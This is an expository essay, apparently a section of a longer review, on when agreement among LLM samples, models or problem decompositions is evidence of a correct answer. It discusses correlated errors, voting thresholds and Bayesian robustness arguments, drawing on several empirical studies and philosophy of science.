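When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a simple majority may be the wrong rule. Suppose five independent reviewers each approve 80% of good programs and 25% of bad ones. Good and bad programs are equally common, and approving a bad one is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

| Approvals required | Good programs rejected | Bad programs approved | Cost |
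|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.68 |

The cost adds the first rate to four times the second. Requiring four approvals is best here, although it rejects many more good programs.

Correlation can change the best threshold, because requiring many approvals filters out fewer bad items when reviewers make the same mistakes. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of their items, chose thresholds for a range of costs, and tested them on the other half. The average loss was 60.25 with a simple majority. Choosing the threshold by cost while assuming independence reduced it to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it further to 50.77.

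So about four fifths of the improvement came from the costs alone. Accounting for correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but most of those changes must have had little effect. For committees made of samples from one model, the whole procedure saved only about 2%. Someone with few labeled examples could reasonably account for the costs first and add the correlations later.

### Do the figures apply to long reasoning paths?

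One-word answers leave little room for samples to differ. If a model puts 99% of the probability on "approve", nearly every sample will be the same, whether the verdict is right or wrong. A long derivation has many points at which samples can diverge. Althoubi's reasoning models gained 9.2 points on AIME from eight samples, which could not have happened if the samples had been nearly identical.

In a small test of this, Li and Hai had five models reason before judging 200 factual claims. The latent correlation between samples from one model fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). Between different models, reasoning seemed to reduce the correlation for open models and had no clear effect on the largest commercial ones. In Kohli's study, however, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when the nine models reasoned first. Whether reasoning raises or lowers the correlation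 probably depends on the task and on whether the models' reasoning tends to go wrong in the same place.

These tasks also allow only two verdicts, so all wrong votes agree. On a numerical problem, paths that fail together may still vote for different wrong answers, so a correlation between failures doesn't measure how often the wrong answers match.

There is hardly any evidence on shared errors between different decompositions. In the database test by Liao and colleagues, the overlap between the failures of direct queries and forced decomposition corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, which makes the two answers together worth about 1.3 independent votes. The correlation is rough, and probably too high, because the system did not split 28 of the 100 questions. Still, it is higher than Kohli's average for different models, so there is no reason to assume that a new decomposition by the same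 model supplies an independent vote.

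## How often do samples and models agree on a wrong answer?

A wrong answer can win a vote only if enough voters give it, and error correlation doesn't measure how often voters give the same wrong answer. Several studies have counted this, some among samples from one model and others among different models.

### Many samples from one model

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analyzes 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, three OpenAI models of April 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, drawing 50 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The table gives the GPQA figures. A result here is one participant's 50 samples on one question.

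| Model and prompt | Average agreement rate | Majority answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's samples nearly always agreed, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of the results with at least 80% agreement. It was wrong in 52% of all results, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a better guide to correctness for mini on the same questions. Its majority answer was wrong in 36% of the high-agreement results and in about 68% of the others, going by the published figures.

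Ding also computed the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. A correlation of zero would mean that agreement was no guide to correctness. The correlation was positive but weak for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. For mini it was 0.35 on GPQA and 0.52 on AIME, and for GPT-4.1 it was 0.20 and 0.31. Ding suggests that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the study doesn't test this.

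The 48% figure may overstate the problem for self-consistency as people normally use it, because the GPT-4.1 prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When participants added that request for mini, errors among its high-agreement results fell from 39% to 28%. Ding didn't try this with GPT-4.1.

Many of the errors recurred when different participants asked the same question with their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave every participant who tried the question a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement. But usually only two or three people tried each question, and a few questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

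The order of the options explains some of the agreement. Ding asked GPT-4.1 and mini 48 questions, each with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer was the same option, whatever its letter, in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for mini. Both models also avoided option D, regardless of where the correct answer was. Fifty samples drawn with the same option order share this bias.

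In a smaller test with three Claude models, Ding took ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rate for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Opus had the right majority answer on 28 questions and Sonnet on 30, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. Both scores are low, probably because the models were asked for a direct answer. Much smaller open models with long reasoning averaged about 78% on AIME and GPQA-Diamond in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

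### When the answer lies deep in a long text

The position of a fact in a long prompt can also make all the samples fail together. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on texts mostly several thousand words long. Combining eight samples per question gave a statistically significant gain over a single greedy answer in only 3 of 56 comparisons.

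Most of these comparisons didn't involve a vote. For summaries and free-form answers, GPT-4o chose the best of the eight samples, so poor choices by the judge could explain some of the losses. Byerly and Khashabi took a majority vote only on QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. None of the eight models gained significantly there. GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost between 4.3 and 7.8 (95% confidence intervals).

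To find the cause, the researchers gave the models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. When the task was to identify the right document and it came last of thirty, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of eight samples relied on the first document although the answer was in the last. Only the position changed, so it must have caused the extra errors. Changing the temperature or prompt layout did not remove the pattern. Newer models may process long texts more evenly, which would weaken the effect.

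### Different models, same wrong answer

Using several models instead of one removes some of these shared causes, but wrong answers still match far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how models up to the Llama 3 generation of 2024 answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected from random wrong choices |
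|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate overall. On Helm, the regression estimate is about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points on Helm, and about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A different company name also doesn't always mean a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

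Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both count as wrong. This should affect accurate models most, because they have few real errors. Evidence from another task suggests such mistakes aren't the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so the models tended to miss in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

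Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would agree on a wrong answer on 1.3% of the questions, and 2% of their shared answers would be wrong. If instead their errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to the average Kohli found among nine models, and their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, they would agree on a wrong answer on 6.2% of the questions, and 8% of their shared answers would be wrong. Agreement would still raise the chance of being right from 80% to 92%, but errors among the shared answers would be four times as common as in the first case.

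More recent models behave similarly. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their preferences for certain letters would predict. With Claude Opus 4.7, they matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better, a task where two wrong verdicts always match. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between different Gemini models and only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. Mixing strong and weak models may therefore reduce shared errors, though the weaker ones make more errors.

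Lower error correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters judge whether claims were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

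Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence, and they do so more often if each makes many errors. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a pair's accuracy can matter much more than whether the two models belong to the same family. For written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

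### Comparing a vote with its best member

Researchers often conclude that voting fails when it does worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The strongest models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, and the weakest was Command R, from August 2024. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

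The paper concludes that majority voting doesn't help, but this depends on the comparison. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote, and only the top four beat it. Voting would help a lot if someone had several models and no reliable way to rank them, but someone who knows which model is best would do better to use it. In this case, a newcomer to the field could have guessed that Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat Command R, so the vote had little practical value.

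Two other figures in the study are less dramatic than they seem. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers describe as the group "knowing" the answer, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The researchers also report that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this is the share of wrong votes that went to the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, so the figure is not comparable with the 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues found for pairs of models.

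Questions that every model gets wrong limit how accurate any vote can be. Josef Chen (2026) calls this limit the co-failure ceiling in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measured it for 67 models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so Chen argues that they understate how often a large group fails together.

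If no model can solve 17 of the 500 problems, none can score above 96.6% on the test, but Akhtar and colleagues found five models that scored at least 98.2%. Chen graded the answers with a program that compared them with the reference, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. So at least some of the 17 failures are probably grading errors, which would also explain why the pairwise correlations didn't predict them.

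Chen's test with GPQA is more convincing because a panel of five language models graded the answers. When the tested models had to write their own answers instead of choosing an option, all of them were wrong on 12.7% of the questions. With four options, at least one model in a large group will nearly always pick the right one by luck, which hides how often every model lacks the knowledge. But Chen's measure doesn't require the wrong answers to match, so it can't show how often a vote would have produced a clear but wrong majority.

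### Does voting work only where answers can be checked?

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that extra samples help in mathematics and programming because a *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a program that runs the code, can filter out wrong answers. Without a verifier, they say, voting only reinforces the models' shared misconceptions.

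Five open models from 2025 answered 335 yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, with 25 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1. The models were Gemma 3 4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The questions covered facts, common sense, events after the models' training, and expert knowledge.

The researchers compared five ways of combining the samples. The first four were taking a majority vote, choosing the answer given with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the model expected each answer to be. The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they predict that 92% will. "No" wins because it gets 20% of the votes against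 a predicted 8%, and it is correct (the capital is Harrisburg). The rule works if an informed minority knows both the answer and that most people will get it wrong.

No method was consistently better than a single sample. The table shows the plain majority vote at a temperature of 1 on two of the sets, BoolQ for facts and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for expert knowledge.

| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, majority | HLE, one sample | HLE, majority |
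|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

The BoolQ results are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Each majority score is based on 100 questions, so its margin of error is roughly 8 to 10 points, which is larger than the average gain of 1.6 points.

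There are only 35 HLE questions, and they are very unusual. A coin toss would score 50% on them, but the models scored far less, and a vote of all five models was right on just two. HLE consists of questions selected because leading models had answered them wrongly, which on yes-or-no questions favors cases where models lean toward the wrong answer. The result shows that such questions exist and that models from different developers can lean the same way on them, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

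The scores on the Com2Sense common-sense questions look faulty, probably because of an error in counting or scoring the votes. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples but only 38.9% of majority votes, and two other models showed similar drops. Correctly scored votes could produce such a drop only if most of the wrong majorities were narrow. Narrow majorities change easily, yet the majority answer differed between the two temperatures on only 1.5% of these questions. On the questions about future events, every method scored close to 50%, as one would expect if the models had no useful information to combine.

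Another experiment tested whether models agree even when there is no right answer. The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale corrects for a general preference for one letter, so these models must have reacted similarly to the particular strings, which shared knowledge can't explain. But models with no other basis for an answer may follow cues that they would ignore in a real question, so the experiment doesn't show how many real errors arise this way.

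Voting helps in mathematics even without a verifier, contrary to the researchers' claim that it depends on one. Self-consistency uses no verifier, yet it clearly raised the scores of PaLM-540B on GSM8K and of Althoubi's reasoning models on AIME. In the researchers' own data, with 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems, the most common answer was wrong on only 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model.

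A verifier can also select a correct answer that has only a few votes, which vote counting can't do. When the majority answer was wrong, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. More votes would rarely have corrected the MATH errors, but a verifier could have, as long as at least one sample was right.

Yes-or-no questions are closer to the least favorable case for voting than to the most favorable, because wrong votes can't split among several answers and one-word replies leave samples little room to differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead describe them as the most favorable case. How often most voters are wrong depends on the questions, the format and the models, as well as on whether a verifier exists.

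### Choosing models that fail differently

Some groups of models share fewer wrong answers than others, and it seems possible to find them without a test that has known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. These included GPT-5.6, Granite 4.1 and the older GPT-4o mini. To compare two responses $x$ and $y$, they measured how well the texts compress together:

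$$\text{distance} = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Here $C$ is the size of a text after compression, and $xy$ is one response followed by the other. Suppose the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they have nothing in common, they compress to about 900 bytes together, and the distance is 1. If they share many phrases and patterns, they might compress to 650, for a distance of 0.5.

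Two texts can also score as similar just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the comparison with the characters of each response shuffled and removed whatever the shuffled version could predict. They call the remainder *inferred generative-process diversity*. Despite the name, it measures differences in how the texts are put together, not in how the models reason, and it may have little to do with approach-level diversity.

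Pairs that differed more on the compression measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and differences in meaning. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after adjustment for compression.

The researchers then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of similar accuracy. They scored each group under two rules. One gives an answer only if at least three of the five models agree, and the other gives the most common answer unless there is a tie. The table shows the averages per 100 questions.

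| Rule | Outcome | Diverse groups | Similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| At least three of five | Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Most common answer | Right | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Most common answer | Wrong | 14.6 | 15.7 |

Under the three-of-five rule, the diverse groups made about a tenth fewer wrong decisions overall, with a reduction on every benchmark. The reduction was largest on HLE, at 4.3 per 100 questions, but the groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On the other nine benchmarks, the reduction averaged 0.9. The researchers chose the groups using open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, so they didn't select them for their benchmark results. But they used the same 38 models throughout, so they haven't tested whether the measure works for new ones.

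The study also adds evidence that voting can help without a verifier. In the diverse groups, the average member answered 65.5% of the questions correctly, and taking the most common answer raised this to 78.1%. The best member, which the researchers identified using the correct answers to half of the questions, scored 84.7% on the other half. Choosing a diverse group improved the vote by little more than a point, while using the best model alone would have added another 6.6 points.

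## When is agreement across decompositions evidence that the answer is right?

Suppose someone asks a model how many years a ferry ran at a small town. Using one decomposition, the model finds that the ferry opened in 1921 and closed in 1968, which makes 47 years. Using another, it finds that the ferry's two operators ran it for 25 and 22 years, which also adds up to 47. The two decompositions share no sub-questions, yet their answers match. This match is stronger evidence for 47 the less often the answers would match if 47 were wrong.

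Bayes' rule makes this exact. It uses odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Agreement raises confidence if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Suppose the first tree's answer of 47 has a 72% chance of being right, which is odds of about 2.6 to 1, and the second tree also reaches 47 in 80% of the cases where 47 is right. If the second tree would repeat a wrong 47 only 2% of the time, the ratio is 40, and confidence rises to 99%. If it would repeat the error 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.3, and confidence rises only to 77%.

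Shared errors make agreement on a wrong answer more likely. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that three leading models acting as judges all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which weakens the evidence from their agreement by roughly the same factor.

How often wrong answers match also depends on how many plausible ones there are. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a rule for this. Suppose the most common wrong answer never has more than a fraction $1/L$ of the total probability of all wrong answers. Its own probability then can't exceed $1/L$, so with enough samples, only the correct answer can have an agreement rate above $1/L$. If errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, $L$ is 2 and any answer with more than half the votes is right. If they split evenly among ten, 11% is enough. If one misreading attracts all the errors,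 $L$ is 1, and no agreement rate shows that an answer is right. Finding $L$ requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the rule explains why agreement is good evidence on some questions but can't identify those questions in advance.

### Which errors survive a change of decomposition?

An error is *removable* if a different decomposition would probably avoid it, and *persistent* if the new decomposition would repeat it. Both kinds can occur in answering the ferry question.

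| Error | Example | Would the other decomposition repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in one branch | 1968 − 1921 = 37 | No, because it never subtracts these years |
| Bad split | Leaving out the second operator, which gives 25 | No, because the opening and closing dates cover both |
| Misread question | Taking the ferry for one in another town of the same name | Yes |
| False belief or source | A town history with the wrong opening year | Yes, if both trees rely on it |
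| Missing document | A newspaper report that the ferry stopped for three years during a war | Yes, unless one of the trees finds it |

Whether an error persists depends on both the error and the pair of decompositions. The wrong opening year persists if the operators' dates come from the same town history, but probably not if they come from the operators' own accounts.

A new decomposition can fix some mistakes in combining the parts but repeat others. In the database test by Liao and colleagues, for example, one query ranked 15 states against each other instead of nationally. A new decomposition might have fixed this if the system did the steps in the wrong order, but would have repeated it if the model took "rank" to mean rank among the 15.

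Kim and colleagues may also have gained so little from voting over three decompositions because some errors persist however the problem is split.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives some examples of persistent errors. It reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper sets aside two of the six as not genuine errors and traces each of the other four to a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. On a chemistry question about enthalpy of formation, for example, all four models made the same modeling assumption and got the same wrong number, whereas arithmetic slips would have led to different numbers.

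Such cases also bear on whether matching reasons are better evidence than matching answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on medical questions, predicts that samples sharing a wrong answer will give different reasons for it, because there is no true mechanism to cite and each sample has to make one up. That is plausible when the samples are guessing, but the four errors in *LLMs as a Jury* shared a reason as well as an answer. A widely taught misconception comes with an explanation, so every tree can repeat both.

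### Why ten agreeing trees can be less convincing than two

A small model shows how the two kinds of error combine. With probability 0.1, a persistent error gives every tree the same wrong answer. Otherwise, each tree is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and its errors scatter evenly over ten wrong answers, each with probability 0.02. If $n$ trees all agree, the probability that they are right is

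$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8^n}{0.9 \times 0.8^n + 0.9 \times 10 \times 0.02^n + 0.1}$$

The three terms in the denominator are the probabilities that all the trees are right, that they all make the same scattered error by chance, and that a persistent error affects them all. The result is 72% for one tree, 85% for two, 82% for three and 49% for ten.

The likelihood ratio explains why confidence rises and then falls. After one tree, the answer has a 72% chance of being right, an 18% chance of being a scattered error and a 10% chance of being the persistent error. A second tree repeats a right answer 80% of the time. It repeats a scattered error 2% of the time and the persistent error every time. Weighted by their chances, that means it repeats a wrong answer 37% of the time. The ratio is 0.80/0.37, or about 2.2, so the second tree's agreement is good evidence that the answer is right.

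Once two trees agree, their answer is very unlikely to be a scattered error. A third tree will repeat it 97% of the time if it is wrong, but only 80% of the time if it is right. The likelihood ratio has dropped to 0.83, so a third matching answer lowers confidence. Every further match multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 0.8. The effective number of votes can't reflect this loss of confidence, because it never falls when votes are added.

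Despite the fall, a vote of ten trees is no worse than a vote of two. In this model, a vote of ten is right on about 90% of all questions, compared with 72% for a single tree. All ten trees agree on only about 20% of the questions, and half of those are the questions with the persistent error. On the other 80%, where at least one tree gives a different answer, the most common answer is almost always right.

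The fall results from assuming that all questions without a persistent error are equally difficult and that a persistent error makes every tree give the same answer. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. In the third column, the trees are right 95% of the time on two thirds of the questions without a persistent error and 50% of the time on the rest, which still averages 80%. In the last column, each tree makes the persistent error only 80% of the time, and the trees that don't make it give scattered wrong answers.

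| Trees that agree | Original model | Unequal difficulty | Persistent error catches 80% of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 49% | 78% | 90% |

When questions vary in difficulty, ten matching answers also suggest that the question is easy, which offsets much of the suspicion. In the extreme case, the trees are always right on 80% of the questions without a persistent error and always wrong on the others. Confidence then rises to 88% and stays there. In the last column, the long-run effect of another matching tree depends on how often sound trees give the right answer and how often the persistent error affects a tree. These rates are equal here, so further matches change nothing. If the error affected only 70% of trees, ten matching answers would be right 97% of the time.

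### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the general effect. It requires a *hidden failure state*, a rare condition in which a test keeps giving the same result whatever the truth is. The paper's first example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory can test the pot for a trace element found in British clay, but the test is wrong 30% of the time. For 1% of pots, the maker added the element, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

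The first few positive results suggest that the pot is from Britain. Confidence peaks at 95% after five positive results, then declines, because a long unbroken run is more typical of a contaminated pot than of a test with a 30% error rate. Confidence is down to 62% after twenty positive results, and it approaches 50% as more accumulate, since contaminated pots are as likely to be Italian as British. In the tree model, confidence approaches zero because the failure state always produces a wrong answer.

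Police line-ups can fail in the same way, for instance if the suspect is the only person who fits the description. Gunn and colleagues use figures from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assume that in a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

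The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule had a sound statistical basis, though they note that the judges discussed the case and so were not independent. In the tree model, too, unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous agreement. If nine of ten trees agree and one dissents, the majority answer is practically certain to be right, because the persistent error would have affected all ten. If the error instead affects each tree 90% of the time, an answer shared by nine of ten trees is right 86% of the time, and one shared by all ten is right only 73% of the time.

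The last example from Gunn and colleagues leads to a plateau instead of a fall. Cryptographic software often uses a test that accepts every prime number and accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. If a memory fault with probability $p_f$ makes the program accept everything, then a composite number chosen to be as deceptive as possible passes $k$ rounds with probability

$$4^{-k}(1-p_f) + p_f$$

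They estimate $p_f$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a machine that has run for a month. After about 21 rounds the first term is as small as the second, and more rounds make almost no difference. The extra rounds do no harm, because a true prime passes every round. Similarly, if a question is so easy that sound trees always agree, adding more trees neither helps nor hurts.

Gunn and colleagues suggest that a decision rule should have an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one, so that it rejects suspiciously consistent evidence. The data so far don't support an upper limit for votes by language models. In the studies by Ding and by Parulekar and colleagues, higher agreement went with higher accuracy. Real questions vary widely in difficulty, so unanimity probably reflects how easy a question is more than it reflects hidden failures, though it doesn't rule them out.

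### Do different routes count if they share assumptions?

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. They call a result *robust* if people reach it in several different ways. The biologist Richard Levins made an early case for robustness in 1966, as Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Every mathematical model of a population simplifies something, so a result might come from the simplification rather than the biology. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify different things. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

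The philosopher William Wimsatt explained the benefit with a calculation. If $n$ methods fail independently, each with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability $p_0^n$. One tree in the model above is wrong 28% of the time, so two independent trees would both be wrong 7.8% of the time, and would agree on a wrong answer much less often. But two trees in the model agree on a wrong answer 10.4% of the time, almost always because of the persistent error.

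Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models that share an assumption aren't independent. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarizes their argument as three cases. If we know one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. If we know they are all false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. In the ferry example, suppose both trees take their dates from the town history. Unless the history is right, their agreement on 47 doesn't show that the ferry ran for 47 years.

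Levins replied that a useful model is always partly true and partly false, and that robustness helps to separate the parts. Let $C$ be the core that the models share, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the parts that differ. If $C$ and $V_1$ together imply the result $R$, and so do $C$ and $V_2$, then

$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2) \Rightarrow R$$

If the variable parts cover all the possibilities, $C$ alone implies $R$. If they cover only many of them, we can be more confident that $R$ comes from the core. In the ferry example, the core includes the town history and the interpretation of the question that both trees share, while the sub-questions and the arithmetic vary. Agreement then supports the claim that 47 follows from the history, but it doesn't support the history itself. Levins accepts that the argument strongly supports a result only if we are also confident in the core.

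Orzack and Sober disagree with Levins less than the tone of their exchange suggests. They are right that agreement between models can't confirm a premise the models share, and he is right that it can show the result doesn't depend on the premises that differ. Agreement across decompositions is therefore good evidence against errors that a change of decomposition would remove, but poor evidence against errors that persist across decompositions.

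### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks that both sides look for diversity in the wrong place. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen of other shapes moved too. Living matter might have been responsible, but powdered minerals also moved. These experiments were far from independent, because they used much the same equipment and a fault in it could have spoiled them all. Each was still informative because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The explanation that remained is the one physicists accept today, that molecules of the liquid strike the particles.

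On this account, a new method adds the right kind of diversity if the favored hypothesis leads us to expect the same result from it and a rival hypothesis leads us to expect a different one. In terms of the likelihood ratio, agreement must be nearly certain if the hypothesis is true and nearly impossible if the rival is. Schupbach shows that the hypothesis then gains at least what the rival had. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $H'$ an incompatible rival, $E$ the earlier results and $R_n$ the new one, the formula reduces to

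$$\frac{P(H \mid E, R_n)}{P(H \mid E)} \approx \frac{1}{1 - P(H' \mid E)}$$

when the new result has no bearing on any other explanation.

After the first ferry tree, 47 has a 72% chance of being right, an 18% chance of being a removable error and a 10% chance of being a persistent one. The second decomposition covers each operator separately instead of subtracting 1921 from 1968, so its agreement rules out most removable errors. Confidence rises from 72% to 88%, a factor of 1/0.82. (The earlier model gives 85% because it allows for sound trees that fail to agree.) A third way of adding up dates from the same town history would then provide almost no further evidence. A tree that takes the dates from the ferry company's accounts would provide more, since it could expose a wrong date in the history. To rule out the wartime gap, someone would have to ask whether the ferry ever stopped running.

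The account also explains why a small difference between decompositions can be more useful than a large one. Two decompositions with entirely different sub-questions may still rely on the same false date, while two that differ only in where they look up the date could expose the error. But someone has to think of a rival explanation, such as a misreading, before they can design a decomposition to rule it out.

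Scholars disagree about how far the account applies when the methods are theoretical models instead of experiments. Harris (2025) examines its limits in that case in *Robustness Reexamined*. Lehtinen argues that agreement between derivations can confirm a claim about the world, but only by strengthening the indirect links between the claim and the evidence, not by making the result itself highly probable. Trees that answer from a language model's memory are closer to derivations than to experiments, since they all draw on what the model already learned. A tree that retrieves a new document adds an observation, so its agreement can be stronger evidence.

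### Should one repeat a decomposition or change it?

It seems obvious that a second decomposition is better evidence than a second run of the first. Philosophers call the general principle the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$, in which case its reports are always correct. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is. Two positive reports from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than one report each from two instruments if

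$$(1-a)(1-r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

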